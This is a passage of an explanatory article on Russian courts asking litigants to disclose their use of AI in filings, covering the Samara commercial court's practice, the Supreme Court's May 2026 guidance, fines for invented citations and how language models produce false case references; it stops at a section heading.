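# Russian courts' requirement to report the use of neural networks in court filings

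## The Russian courts and terms involved

In late October 2026 the Commercial Court of Samara Region, a state court on the Volga that hears business disputes, began asking parties whether they had used AI to prepare their filings, which passages the AI had generated and how they had checked them. Life.ru's *Российские суды начали требовать отчёты об использовании нейросетей* (5 November 2026) describes the court as among the first to adopt the practice and reports that the Telegram news channel Baza found more than ten court documents with such requests. A party's answer, or AI disclosure, covers its procedural documents (the claim, response, motions and written explanations) and, in Samara, its evidence.

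### Two branches of courts

Two branches of state courts hear most Russian litigation. The courts of general jurisdiction hear civil, family and criminal cases, and most other matters involving individuals. The commercial courts hear business disputes and insolvency cases. Each branch had its own supreme court until a constitutional amendment of February 2014 merged the two courts, according to the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's *Overview of the Judicial System of the Russian Federation*. A single Supreme Court now heads both branches, but below it they remain separate, with different judges, buildings and routes of appeal.

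The Russian name for a commercial court, *arbitrazhny sud*, is often mistranslated. The English version of the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's *On Preparing Civil Cases for Court Trial* (2026) uses "arbitration court". *Arbitrazh Procedural Code of the Russian Federation* (2002), an English text of the procedure code on the website of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, calls the judges "arbitrators" and their judgments "awards". These are federal courts, not private arbitration panels. The president appoints their judges, and their decisions bind everyone in the country.

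Each branch also has its own code: the Civil Procedure Code for the courts of general jurisdiction and the Commercial Procedure Code for the commercial courts. The codes have much in common, but the Supreme Court issues separate guidance on each. In its May 2026 guidance on the Civil Procedure Code, it wrote that parties must tell the court when they submit factual information they obtained with AI. Its guidance on the same stage of a commercial case dates from June 2024 and does not mention AI. The Samara court works under the Commercial Procedure Code. A consumer suing a shop in a district court may therefore be subject to different rules from a company suing its customer in Samara, a distinction lost in headlines about what "Russian courts" now demand.

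### A business claim from filing to appeal

A Samara supplier suing a customer over an unpaid invoice files a statement of claim, on paper or through My Arbitr, the commercial courts' online filing system. If the claim meets the formal requirements, the judge accepts it in a ruling (*opredelenie*), which is a decision on a step in the case. The judgment is the decision that ends the dispute at first instance.

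The next stage is preparation for trial, which the Supreme Court's June 2024 guidance, *О подготовке дела к судебному разбирательству в арбитражном суде*, treats as compulsory in every first-instance case, however simple. A single judge conducts it. The judge issues a ruling on preparation, or includes it in the ruling that accepts the claim, and sets out what each side has to do and by when. The judge may also invite the customer to file a response and both sides to submit evidence. This is the earliest point at which a judge can question the parties, and the ruling could easily include a standard paragraph about AI. The code provides no separate appeal against the ruling on preparation, so a party that objected to such a paragraph would have to raise the objection with the judge or in an appeal against the judgment.

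The customer then files its response, and each side shows the other the evidence it relies on. The judge may also interview the parties, more than once if necessary, to find out which facts they dispute, which evidence they consider reliable or unreliable, and what is still missing. A judge who could not find a decision cited in the claim could raise this then, without any special rule on AI. Judges may also look things up themselves in open sources such as the company register, the land register or the postal service's tracking pages, and the parties may then argue about whether the information is accurate.

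The consequences of not submitting evidence depend on whether the judge ordered it or only proposed it. A party that has trouble obtaining evidence can ask the judge to order whoever holds it, including the opponent, to hand it over. Anyone who ignores the order without good reason risks a court fine, which the judge imposes for misconduct in the case regardless of who wins. More often, judges only propose that a party submit evidence for its own side. Under the 2024 guidance, they cannot fine a party for not doing so, but the party risks losing for lack of proof.

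A question about how someone wrote a document does not fit easily into this scheme, because the answer is hardly evidence in a dispute over, for example, an unpaid invoice. Article 16 of the code is broader. It makes a court's demands for "information" and "explanations" binding on those who receive them, with liability for failure to comply, according to WIPO's translation of the code as it stood in December 2011.

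Preparation normally ends with a preliminary hearing, where the judge decides whether the case is ready for the main hearing. The judge can pause the preliminary hearing for up to five days so the parties can bring more evidence. If nobody objects, the judge can go straight to the main hearing, examine the evidence, hear the arguments and give judgment. Cases under the simplified procedure have no preliminary hearing.

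The losing party can appeal. Under the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's *Law on Commercial Courts* (1995), an appeal from Samara goes to the Eleventh Appellate Commercial Court, which reconsiders both the facts and the law. A further appeal, called cassation, goes to the Commercial Court of the Volga Circuit, which checks only whether the lower courts acted lawfully. The Supreme Court, which has a chamber for economic disputes, is above both.

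### Plenum clarifications and the weight of past decisions

The 2024 and 2026 guidance documents are Plenum clarifications, which have no close counterpart in English or American law. A Plenum clarification is general guidance on applying the law that the full bench of the Supreme Court adopts outside any particular case. The Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's *Law on the Supreme Court* (2014) gives the purpose as the uniform application of legislation. The judges study how courts have been deciding a type of question and then vote on a text, with at least two thirds of the serving members present. The text reads rather like a statute, with numbered paragraphs tied to articles of a code.

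The articles of the 2014 law that empower the Plenum to issue clarifications do not formally require lower courts to follow them. The Commercial Procedure Code makes judges subject only to the constitution and federal laws. Its Article 13 lists the rules on which judges decide cases, from the constitution and treaties down to municipal acts and, in some cases, business custom, but does not include clarifications.

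In practice, a judge who departs from a clarification takes some risk, because the Supreme Court sits at the top of both routes of appeal and can overturn a judgment that conflicts with its reading of the law. The Court's 2024 guidance also requires a judge preparing a commercial case to analyse the practice laid down in Plenum resolutions, and its 2026 guidance has a similar instruction for civil cases. Lower courts routinely follow clarifications, and the code allows them to cite Plenum resolutions in the reasoning of a judgment.

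It is harder to say where explaining a code becomes adding to it. Lopatin, a master's student at Moscow State University, calls the 2024 guidance a local "procedural revolution" started by the Plenum rather than the legislature in the conference paper *Активность арбитражного суда в контексте разъяснений Пленума ВС РФ* (2025). A student paper carries little authority, but the complaint is understandable. If a duty appears only in a clarification, a party can reasonably ask which article of the code it clarifies.

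Ordinary court decisions have even lower formal standing. Russia belongs to the continental legal tradition, in which statutes are the source of law and a court's decision in one case does not bind other courts in later cases. Article 13 omits court decisions as well. Yet Russian lawyers fill their filings with "practice", meaning past decisions in similar cases, because regional judges want to avoid reversal and a higher court's past decisions are the best guide to how it will rule.

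Российская газета's *В Вологодской области компанию оштрафовали за выдуманные нейросетью факты в иске* (2026) reports that a court in Vologda, in north-west Russia, fined a company 30,000 roubles for citing decisions in four cases that the court could not find in the commercial courts' case database. The company had attributed all four to the Commercial Court of the North-Western Circuit, which reviews Vologda judgments in cassation. Apart from Supreme Court decisions, real decisions from that court would have been about the most persuasive a Vologda litigant could cite.

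A false citation cannot oblige a Russian judge to rule a certain way, as a false precedent might in a common-law court. It can still mislead a judge who trusts it, and the opponent and the court waste time looking for a decision that does not exist.

### How language models produce invented citations

A language model, which the Russian press usually calls a "neural network", is an AI system that generates text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To write an answer, the system calculates a probability for every possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It does not look up real cases during this process unless it has been connected to a search tool.

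This process is poorly suited to court citations. The number of a commercial case from Samara begins with A55, the code for that court, followed by a serial number, a slash and the year. The format never varies, so a model reproduces it easily. The serial number is arbitrary, so the facts of the case don't help to predict it. If a decision appeared often in the training text, the correct digits will have a high probability. If it appeared once or never, the probability is spread across many digits, and the system selects some anyway. The result is an invented citation, a reference to a decision, rule or quotation that does not exist, often with a fluent summary of what the court supposedly held. It looks exactly like a genuine citation because the model produces the format in the same way.

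Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical basis for this. ("Hallucination" is the field's usual name for plausible but false output.) They show that, after its first stage of training, a model should get arbitrary facts such as birthdays wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Case numbers are arbitrary in the same sense, and few people write about a routine first-instance judgment. Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training has not removed the problem. Most tests of models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to score well produce models that guess.

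Connecting the model to a legal database helps a good deal. The software first searches the database for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so the model can copy a case number instead of reconstructing one. But the search may return a decision on a different point, or one that a higher court has since overturned. The model may also misstate what a real decision held, or fill a gap in the search results with material from its training. These errors are harder to catch than an invented case, because anyone who looks up the number will find a real decision. Searching the open web offers less protection, because web pages also contain bad citations. The Vologda company told the court that it had copied its cases from the internet, though it could not say where.

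In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured how much a legal database helps. They put more than 200 questions about American law to commercial research tools and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI, which searches the LexisNexis database, hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, on 43%. These figures include every kind of false or unsupported answer, so the share of wholly invented cases was smaller. The tests date from 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the percentages do not describe current models. They also do not estimate how often the tools would fail on questions of Russian law.

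In *Artificial Intelligence in Courts, Arbitration and Issues of "Hallucinations"* (2026), the Russian legal scholars Klementiev and Kasatkina propose two remedies for hallucinations. The first is to develop better generative programs that do not hallucinate. The second is to check legal texts and procedural documents thoroughly for false data whenever there is reason to believe that someone drafted them with AI. A party that discloses its use of AI gives the judge that reason, even when the filing is fluent and correctly formatted and would otherwise raise little suspicion.

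## What the courts ask parties to report

According to Life.ru, a party in Samara must tell the court more than just that a neural network helped with the text. Life.ru cites Baza and paraphrases the requirement without quoting a ruling, so the judges' wording may differ.

### The filings and the questions

The request covers procedural documents and evidence, which together make up nearly everything a party submits to a first-instance court. Even a short motion to postpone a hearing falls within it. A judge can check an AI-written legal argument against the statutes, but may have nothing to compare with an AI-generated photograph or table of figures. The judge then has to consider whether the evidence is genuine before considering what it proves.

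The Supreme Court's May 2026 guidance for civil cases is narrower than the requirement in Samara because it concerns factual information that a party obtained with AI. A company that used AI only to write its legal argument would apparently have nothing to report under the guidance but much to report in Samara.

Life.ru does not say whether a party that used no AI has to state this. If a party says nothing, the judge cannot tell whether it wrote everything itself or overlooked the question. A one-sentence denial would settle this, but whoever signs it has to know how colleagues, outside lawyers and the client produced their parts of the file.

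Generated passages are easy to identify when someone has pasted three paragraphs from a chatbot into a claim, but much harder when a lawyer and a chatbot have repeatedly revised a draft. Still, a label that doesn't identify them would not help a judge much, because the judge would not know which pages of a fifteen-page claim to check first. Such a label is enough for an illustration, like the one in Life.ru's article, which the caption credits to ChatGPT, at the newsroom's request.

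The question about checking is probably the most useful, because an honest party has to do the check before it can describe it. According to Российская газета, the Vologda company that cited four untraceable decisions told the court that they had no bearing on its case anyway. If the court had asked beforehand how the company had checked the decisions, the company would have had no acceptable answer and might have removed them.

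Vedomosti's *Верховный суд рекомендовал адвокатам проверять документы после использования ИИ* (2026) says that in September the Supreme Court recommended that advocates check their documents after using AI. One side's representative had cited an AI-generated court clarification. The Supreme Court did not ask for a report, but the Samara request calls for both a check and a written account of it, which the judge and the opponent can then hold the party to.

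### Request or order

Life.ru's wording varies on how binding the request is. The headline says that courts have begun to "require" reports, but the opening paragraph says that they "may ask" for the details. Further down, the article says that courts "invite" parties to disclose, and two sentences later it says that specifying the generated passages is "necessary".

Under the 2024 guidance, Russian courts can fine a party for ignoring an order to hand over evidence but not for declining a proposal to submit it. Life.ru uses the verb *predlagat'* ("invite"), which belongs to the same word family as the formula Russian judges usually use to propose that a party file something. If Baza took the word from the rulings, the Samara judges are proposing disclosure, and a party that stays silent probably risks the judge's suspicion more than a fine. But the journalists may have chosen the verb themselves,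 perhaps to vary their wording, in which case it is not evidence of how the rulings are phrased.

Life.ru reports neither a deadline for answering nor a specific penalty for failing to answer. Each case may well have a deadline, since rulings on preparation normally set them. Life.ru says that courts may fine parties for submitting knowingly false information or abusing their procedural rights. Both grounds would fit a dishonest answer, or a filing full of invented citations, better than a failure to answer.

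Most litigants will answer anyway, because the judge who asks will also decide the case. A supplier seeking payment has little to gain from arguing about whether "invite" means "require".

### Korolyova's reading

Elena Korolyova, an insolvency lawyer, told Baza that a party must notify the court if it used AI to prepare materials it submits in the case. She said that someone who consulted a chatbot only to analyse their own situation does not need to report it.

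This is a practising lawyer's interpretation, not the court's wording. Life.ru does not say whether Korolyova acted in any of the cases or had a ruling to consult. Her reading fits the list of filings, since every item on it is something a party submits to the court. For example, a director who asks a chatbot whether a debt is worth suing over and then calls a lawyer has not submitted anything to the court.

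The reporting requirement is less clear when private research ends up in a filing. Suppose the director asks the chatbot when the limitation period expires and types the answer into the claim in their own words. Korolyova's test is whether the party used AI to prepare the material, and here it did. The court also asks which passages the AI generated. Strictly, there are none, although the date, which is the risky part of the sentence, came from the AI. The party can answer both questions truthfully by saying that it used AI, that AI generated none of the text, and that it checked the date against the statute.

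Life.ru adds, without attributing the point to Korolyova, that there is no standard form and parties may disclose in any format. A paragraph at the end of the claim should therefore do as well as a separate document. The article concludes that the courts are neither banning neural networks nor requiring people to report every conversation with a chatbot. That conclusion is Life.ru's own, though it follows from Korolyova's reading.

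### How reliable the report is

Life.ru relays Baza's findings, so the two outlets count as one source. The core of the story is still credible. Baza named a court and described documents that a sceptic could look for in the commercial courts' online database of rulings. The story also fits the Supreme Court's guidance in May and the series of fines for invented citations this autumn. Life.ru receives funding from Russia's digital development ministry, but it is hard to see what the ministry would gain from a false report about court paperwork in Samara.

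The scale of the practice is much less certain. Life.ru gives no case numbers for the "more than ten" documents and does not say how many cases or judges they involve, or whether all come from Samara. Judges can reuse paragraphs from one ruling to the next, so one judge with a new template could produce ten such documents within days. A court-wide policy could also produce them. The report supports the claim that at least one judge in Samara has been asking these questions. It is weaker evidence that the whole court has adopted a rule, and weaker still for the headline's claim about "Russian courts".

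Life.ru calls the Samara court "one of the first" to do this, which implies that there are others, but it names none and gives no evidence that the practice has spread. Some courts elsewhere have responded to AI without requiring parties to report its use. These include the Commercial Court of the West Siberian Circuit, which has imposed fines after the event, according to Prime's *Суды начали штрафовать за использование ИИ при составлении исков* (2026). In St Petersburg, Daria Lebedeva, head of the courts' joint press service, tried to measure the use of AI by running 220 claims from the city's district courts and magistrates through three detection programs, Российская газета's *Иск по поводу отмены концерта Канье Уэста помог составить ИИ* (2026) reports.

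The practice began in late October, so it was at most a couple of weeks old when the press reported it in November. Ten documents in that time could be the start of a widespread practice or one judge's experiment.

### A worked example: a supplier's debt claim

Suppose a Samara company delivers packaging worth 1,000,000 roubles on Monday 7 September 2026 and the customer does not pay. The contract allows ten working days for payment and sets a penalty of 0.1% of the debt for each day of delay. The supplier's lawyer uses a language model to draft the legal argument, summarise the contract for the factual part of the claim, and correct the grammar of the whole text.

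The request plainly covers the legal argument, because the model generated it, it appears in the statement of claim, and invented citations usually appear there. The lawyer should identify the generated paragraphs and explain how they were checked. This means reading the current text of each cited article and the full text of each cited decision, and comparing every quotation word for word. Finding a decision's number in the database is not enough, since the model's account of what the court held may still be wrong.

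The request also covers the contract summary, which looks more harmless but could easily contain an unnoticed error. Suppose the model turns "ten working days" into "ten days". The last day for payment moves from 21 September to 17 September, and the supplier claims four extra days of penalty, or 4,000 roubles. Searching a case database would not catch this error. The lawyer has to compare the summary with the signed contract and should state in the disclosure that they did. If the lawyer had asked for the summary only to get to know the file, and then written the claim from the contract itself, they would not have to report it under Korolyova's reading.

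Grammar correction is harder to classify. The lawyer used AI to prepare the claim, but if it only moved commas and fixed word endings, it did not generate a passage in the ordinary sense. However, a model asked to correct grammar may also rewrite sentences in ways that alter their meaning. It could change "the customer did not dispute the debt" to "the customer acknowledged the debt", and under Russian law, acknowledging a debt can restart the limitation period. Lawyers can be sure they are truthfully reporting a language correction only if they compare the two versions line by line.

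A disclosure for this claim could be short. The text below is an illustration, not an official form or a quotation from a real case.

> To the Commercial Court of Samara Region, case No. [number]
>
> Statement on the use of AI in the statement of claim of [date]
>
> The claimant used [name of system] to prepare the statement of claim.
>
> The system generated the summary of the supply contract in paragraphs 4–6 and the first draft of the legal argument in paragraphs 12–19. It also corrected spelling and grammar throughout the text.
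>
> The claimant's representative, [name], compared paragraphs 4–6 with the signed contract. For paragraphs 12–19, the representative read the current text of every cited article and the full text of both cited court decisions in the commercial courts' case database, and compared all quotations with the originals. The representative also reviewed each language correction for changes of meaning.
>
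> The claimant did not use AI to create or alter the contract, the delivery note or the other attached evidence.
>
> [Date, signature]

Naming the system is voluntary, since Life.ru does not list it among the things a party has to report. Prompts and chat history are not listed either, and they could reveal the supplier's view of its own weak points. The sentence on the attached evidence matters more, because the request covers evidence and a customer with few other defences may suggest that the delivery note is fake.

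Each side sees the other's filings, so the customer's lawyer will know from the disclosure to start with paragraphs 12 to 19. This should do the supplier little harm if it really did check them. If it did not, it has signed a false account of its own work, which is harder to excuse than a careless citation.

### Uses that the request may or may not cover

AI translation of evidence is likely to need reporting. All the text in an AI translation of a foreign supplier's letter is generated, even though the ideas are the letter author's, and a wrong word can change what the letter proves. The Commercial Procedure Code already requires a certified translation of written evidence in a foreign language, so a person is ordinarily responsible for the result. It would still be sensible for the party to say that AI produced the first version and who compared it with the original. Translating a foreign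 article for the lawyer's own background reading is private use under Korolyova's test.

The case for reporting is weaker when a lawyer uses AI only for search. A lawyer who asks an AI tool for decisions on late payment, opens the ones it finds and writes about them independently has filed no generated text. But the tool affected the filing by selecting the decisions the lawyer saw, so a broad reading of "used to prepare" would cover it. That reading would also cover many people who hardly notice they are using AI, because search engines now place AI-written answers above the links. The sensible dividing line is whether the lawyer read the decision or relied on the tool's description of it. A lawyer who relied on the description has taken a factual statement from AI and should report it.

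A draft that a lawyer has rewritten is the hardest of these to classify, because each pass leaves less of the model's text, and after five perhaps no original sentence survives. Life.ru's account does not specify when a passage stops being "generated". It makes more sense to ask whether any fact, quotation or citation in the final version came from the model than to count surviving words, because a lawyer can replace every sentence and still keep an invented decision. If any did, a line such as "AI produced the first draft; the representative rewrote it and checked all references" covers the point and takes almost no effort to add.

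Read literally, the request seems to cover documents written before the dispute, which its drafters may not have considered. Suppose the supplier had used a chatbot to write the contract in 2025, long before any dispute, and the contract is now evidence. The supplier would have to disclose that use. But the contract binds the parties because they signed it, regardless of who or what wrote it, and there is no outside fact to check it against. The disclosure would not help a judge who is worried about false information.

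A threshold would remove much of this uncertainty. Ciarb, a professional body, has set one for private arbitration. Its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) requires disclosure where the use of AI may affect the evidence or the outcome, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration*. Under that test, the supplier would have to report an AI translation of a disputed clause but not its spelling corrections. As Life.ru describes it, the Samara request has no such threshold. But adding one would leave the party itself to judge what might affect the outcome, and a party that trusts its chatbot too much is likely to judge wrongly.

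## Whether the law obliges parties to report AI use

Parties in the courts of general jurisdiction have had to report some uses of AI since 21 May 2026, when the Supreme Court's Plenum adopted a resolution on preparing civil cases for trial. The matching resolution for the commercial courts has no such rule, so a Samara judge who asks about AI has to rely on general powers under the Commercial Procedure Code. Those powers give the judge much stronger grounds for asking the question than for punishing a party who doesn't answer it.

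### The AI sentence in Resolution No. 15

Plenum Resolution No. 15 requires people participating in a civil case to tell the court if they have submitted "information about facts obtained using artificial intelligence technologies." This duty is set out in a single sentence, the fifth paragraph of point 42. Life.ru mentioned the duty in November without naming the resolution.

"Information about facts" (*svedeniya o faktakh*) is a legal term that Article 55 of the Civil Procedure Code uses to define evidence. The rest of point 42 also deals with whether evidence is relevant, admissible, reliable and sufficient. The Plenum's list of permitted kinds of evidence, in the paragraph just before the AI sentence, begins with the parties' explanations. A claimant's own account of what happened can therefore fall under the duty, even if no documents are attached to it.

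"Obtained" is narrower than "generated" or "drafted", because it concerns where the content came from. A seller who asks a chatbot to find the payment deadline in a long contract and copies the answer has obtained a fact from AI. This isn't the case if the seller already knows that the goods arrived on 7 September and only asks the chatbot to phrase this politely. The Russian grammar is slightly odd because the participle agrees with "facts" rather than "information", so the literal meaning is that the facts themselves came from AI. Life.ru's paraphrase says instead that the information was obtained using AI, which is the more sensible reading.

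The duty falls on "persons participating in the case", a category that covers the parties, third parties, prosecutors and some public bodies. The resolution lists representatives, experts and witnesses separately, so the client must report AI use even if only the lawyer used the tool. An expert who wrote an opinion with AI has no duty to report it under this sentence, although the party that submits the opinion may have one.

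"Must" (*dolzhny*) is plainly mandatory, and elsewhere in the resolution the Plenum uses *vprave* for things a person may choose to do. But the Plenum set no deadline, form or penalty. It did not require parties to say which passages AI generated or how they checked them, and it did not tell judges to exclude unreported material. In the next paragraph, the Plenum reminds courts that evidence obtained in breach of the law has no legal force. An opponent might argue that this rule covers unreported AI material, but the argument is weak because failing to report material after obtaining it is different from obtaining it unlawfully, and a clarification is not itself a law.

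The Plenum did not say which article of the Civil Procedure Code the duty clarifies. The sentence on AI cites nothing, although the paragraphs on either side of it both cite Article 55 and most points of the 30-page resolution include a citation. If the code had a rule on AI disclosure, the Plenum would almost certainly have referred to it.

The most likely basis, though not a reason the Plenum gave, is that judges must decide whether evidence is reliable, which is easier when they know where it came from. Point 45 of the resolution fits this reading. It requires judges who look something up themselves in a register or a court database to announce it to the parties and add it to the case file, and the parties may dispute its reliability. A party that takes its facts from a chatbot is in a similar position, since nobody else in the case can see the source unless the party reveals it.

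### Facts and legal argument

The civil duty and the Samara request overlap only in part.

| | Resolution No. 15 | Samara request, as Life.ru describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Civil Procedure Code | Commercial Procedure Code |
| Material covered | Information about facts | Claims, responses, motions, written explanations and evidence |
| Legal argument | Not covered | Covered |
| What the party reports | That it used AI | That it used AI, which passages AI generated and how it checked them |

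If the packaging dispute had arisen between two private individuals and gone to a district court, the claimant would have to report the AI summary of the contract in paragraphs 4–6 of the claim, because the model extracted facts from a document. The claimant would not have to report the AI-drafted legal argument in paragraphs 12–19, or the grammar correction as long as it did not change the facts.

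This seems backwards, since the autumn's fines were for invented citations. The reason is probably that in Russian courts the parties prove the facts, while the judge is responsible for finding the law. Point 9 of the resolution restates that judges are not bound by the legal rules the parties cite and may apply rules that neither side mentioned. In theory, a bad legal argument does little damage because the judge will apply the correct article anyway, but a false factual claim that nobody challenges can end up in the judgment.

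In practice judges are busy, and a plausible citation can influence them. Covering this would stretch the clarification, because the definition of evidence concerns the circumstances of the dispute. Whether a circuit court once ruled for some other company is not one of those circumstances, even though the existence of a court decision is a fact in ordinary speech. An earlier judgment between the same parties, on the same claim and the same grounds, is different because it requires the judge to terminate the new case. A party that relied on an AI-invented judgment of this kind would therefore be submitting false information about a fact.

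A commercial judge has better reasons than a district judge to ask about legal argument. Article 125 of the Commercial Procedure Code requires claimants to support their demands with references to legislation, and the article on responses requires something similar of defendants. An ordinary civil claim in a district court needs no such references. Resolution No. 12, the 2024 guidance for the commercial courts, also includes working out which legislation applies among the judge's tasks in preparing a case. A judge who uses the parties' filings for this has good reason to ask whether anyone has checked the articles and decisions cited in them. Life.ru does not report what reasons, if any, the Samara judges gave.

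### From one code to the other

The Plenum's stated purpose for Resolution No. 15 is the correct and uniform application of the Civil Procedure Code. The resolution's last point repeals the 2008 guidance on preparing civil cases and leaves Resolution No. 12 unchanged.

Resolution No. 12 does not mention AI, but this is weak evidence that parties in the commercial courts have no duty to report its use, since the Plenum adopted the resolution in June 2024, well before the current fines. The Plenum also did not amend the resolution in May 2026, which is slightly better evidence because it gives guidance to both branches and could have added a matching sentence for the commercial courts. But it was replacing an 18-year-old text on civil cases at the time, and there is no sign that it considered the commercial courts and decided against a duty there.

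A commercial judge might be able to borrow the civil rule, because both codes allow procedural analogy. If a code has no rule for a situation, the court applies a rule for a similar situation or, if there is none, the general principles of justice. The Plenum borrows across codes in Resolution No. 15 itself. Point 66 covers what a ruling that sets a trial date must contain, and there the Plenum cites the analogy provision of the Civil Procedure Code together with Article 137 of the Commercial Procedure Code. For breaks in a preliminary hearing, it cites an article from the code that governs disputes with public authorities.

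In both cases, though, the Plenum could draw on an existing article. No article establishes the duty to report AI use. A Samara judge looking for a civil rule to apply by analogy would find only a sentence of guidance, so the analogy fails in its strict form.

A looser argument works better. Article 64 of the Commercial Procedure Code defines evidence as "information about facts", in almost the same words as the Civil Procedure Code. If parties should report such information when it comes from AI in a district court, it is hard to see why they should not in a commercial court. A commercial judge could find the Plenum's view persuasive without treating it as binding. That would justify asking about AI use in evidence and factual statements, but not in legal argument, which the Plenum's sentence on civil cases does not cover either.

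The two resolutions differ in some details, so a commercial lawyer cannot assume that every paragraph written for civil cases also applies in the commercial courts. For example, only Resolution No. 15 directs judges to announce what they have looked up themselves.

Life.ru mentions the May clarification as background to the Samara practice but does not report that the Samara judges cited it. The judges may have had it in mind, but so far only journalists have made the connection.

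### What a commercial judge can already ask

#### Powers during preparation

The strongest legal basis for the Samara request is the judge's powers at the preparation stage. Resolution No. 12 treats the code's list of preparatory steps as open. Judges can already ask the parties which evidence they consider reliable, so it would be strange if they could not also ask whether someone had produced a document, such as a delivery note, with AI.

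The open list describes steps that the judge may take, and each of the Plenum's examples, such as adding a co-defendant or ordering an expert examination, rests on its own article of the code. The list does not obviously give the judge power to create new duties for the parties.

The judge is also supposed to choose steps in light of the nature of the dispute and the applicable legislation. A question about AI easily meets this standard if the judge has just failed to find a cited decision in the database. A boilerplate paragraph in every ruling meets it less well, because nothing in the case has prompted it. The argument for including the paragraph anyway is that invented citations look genuine, so a judge who waits for a specific suspicion will miss some of them.

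Article 41 of the code comes closest to authorising the request directly. It requires participants to perform the duties set by the code and other federal laws, and those the court imposes on them in accordance with the code. A judge can therefore create an obligation for one party in one case. But because the obligation must be imposed "in accordance with the code", it still depends on the court's preparation powers and the wording of the ruling. Article 41, like the general duty in Article 16 to comply with a court's demands, supports an obligation to answer if the judge ordered the party to do so, but not if the judge only invited an answer.

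#### Good faith

Article 41 also requires parties to use their procedural rights in good faith. The civil code has the same rule. In point 20 of Resolution No. 15, the Plenum gives examples of violations, such as filing repeated motions only to delay the case or obstructing other participants. The judge may then order the responsible party to bear the legal costs. If a party systematically resists timely preparation, the judge may also order it to compensate the other side for lost time.

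None of this has much to do with how someone wrote a document. A lawyer who drafts a careful claim with a language model without disclosing it has not obviously abused any right, and a ban on abuse does not readily imply a duty to volunteer information.

Good faith matters much more once the party has answered. A false statement that it used no AI, or that it checked every citation, would be bad faith on almost any reading. The Vologda court needed no disclosure rule to treat the company's citation of untraceable decisions as disrespect to the court. According to Российская газета, the court stressed that parties may not deliberately cite non-existent clarifications or knowingly misquote court decisions.

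It is hard for a court to find that a lawyer who trusted a chatbot acted "deliberately." It is easier if the lawyer signed a statement that they had read all four decisions in full when none of them exists.

#### The burden of proof

Each party must prove the facts it relies on and, under Article 65 of the Commercial Procedure Code, show its evidence to the other side in advance. Although the Russian term for this is also "disclosure" (*raskrytie*), it does not require a party to disclose how it used AI. In Resolution No. 12, the Plenum defines it as presenting all the evidence a party has that could establish the facts supporting its own claims or objections. A chat history in which a lawyer polished a paragraph would not establish such facts.

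A party that does not report its use of AI may still fail to meet its burden of proof. Suppose the supplier files an AI-generated table of deliveries and does not explain where the figures came from. The judge may find the table unreliable and the deliveries unproven. Under the code, a party bears the risk of its own failure to act, so the supplier may lose part of its claim even though it has broken no rule.

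A judge who doubts the table can also invite the supplier to file the underlying invoices, which is simpler than asking about AI. If the invoices match the table, it no longer matters what produced it. This works only for facts recorded in documents.

### Objections to a binding duty

#### No statutory rule

A litigant can reasonably argue that parliament, rather than the Plenum or a judge, should create new obligations. On this view, complying with the Samara judges' request to report AI use is voluntary.

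Supporters of the requirement usually reply that no code could list every question a judge may ask a party. Judges set deadlines, ask for clearer calculations and tell parties to explain inconsistencies without a separate article for each. Answering three questions about AI takes a few minutes if the lawyer has done the checks.

The reply convincingly justifies asking about AI use, but it is much less convincing as a justification for a penalty. Someone facing a fine should be able to find the rule they broke, and a company reading the Commercial Procedure Code before filing its claim would find nothing about AI. A judge reduces this problem by ordering an answer in a ruling, which gives the party notice in its own case, but not by merely inviting one.

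#### The closed list of requirements

Articles 125 and 126 of the Commercial Procedure Code list what a claim must contain and what the claimant must attach. The list includes the names of the parties, the demands, the facts and evidence behind them, the calculation of the sum and proof of payment of the court fee. It does not include a statement about AI, and a judge cannot add items to it. The list in the Civil Procedure Code does not include one either.

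The list of required items is decisive when the court considers whether to accept a claim. If an item is missing, the judge gives the claimant time to correct the claim and returns it if the claimant does not. A missing AI disclosure is not a ground for either step, and a claimant whose claim was returned for that reason could appeal. In Samara, the court asks about AI use in its ruling on preparation. By then it has already accepted the case, so a missing disclosure cannot affect acceptance. For civil cases, the Plenum expressly forbids preparatory steps before the case has opened.

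Yana Kirillova, a founding partner of the law firm Kupriyanov, Kirillova and Partners, told Prime that current models can produce a claim that a court will accept. She added that the claimant may still lose, and that the claim may bring the claimant more trouble than benefit.

Once the court has accepted a claim, the closed list of what a claim must contain is a weaker objection to a disclosure requirement, because the list does not cover what a judge may ask during the case. It is still hard to find a ground for rejecting a later filing over a missing disclosure. The judge has to consider a response even if it lacks one. Judges can decline evidence that is irrelevant or of a kind the law does not allow, but leaving out the disclosure does not make a document either of these. The realistic consequence is that the judge reads the document more sceptically.

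#### Lawyer-client confidentiality

Russia's 2002 law on advocates, who are members of the bar, protects any information connected with the legal help an advocate gives a client. The bar's ethics code extends this protection to the advocate's whole file on the case. These protections easily cover how an advocate drafted a claim, including the tools and notes they used. An advocate could therefore object that a court has no right to ask whether they used AI.

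The objection is weaker than it looks, mainly because the Samara questions concern documents the party has chosen to file. Saying that a model generated paragraphs 12–19, and that someone checked the quotations against the originals, reveals little about what the client told the advocate. The questions, as Life.ru reports them, do not cover prompts, rejected drafts or legal advice. A party asked for those would have a much stronger case for refusing. The duty in Resolution No. 15 also falls on the client, who is free to reveal their own secrets.

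Many litigants cannot use the objection. Representatives in the commercial courts generally need a law degree but do not have to be advocates, and companies often send an in-house lawyer, whose work the law on advocates does not protect. Both procedure codes do protect representatives in general from being questioned as witnesses about what they learned in that role, so a judge who doubted a disclosure could not simply call the lawyer to testify.

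Reporting AI use can put an advocate's interests in conflict with the client's. An advocate who pasted a client's confidential contract into a public chatbot may already have broken the duty of secrecy, and a truthful disclosure could reveal this. The advocate would then have a personal reason to say as little as possible, while the client needed to give a full answer. A limited disclosure eases the conflict but does not remove it, because the opponent or the client may still guess what happened.

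### What would settle the question

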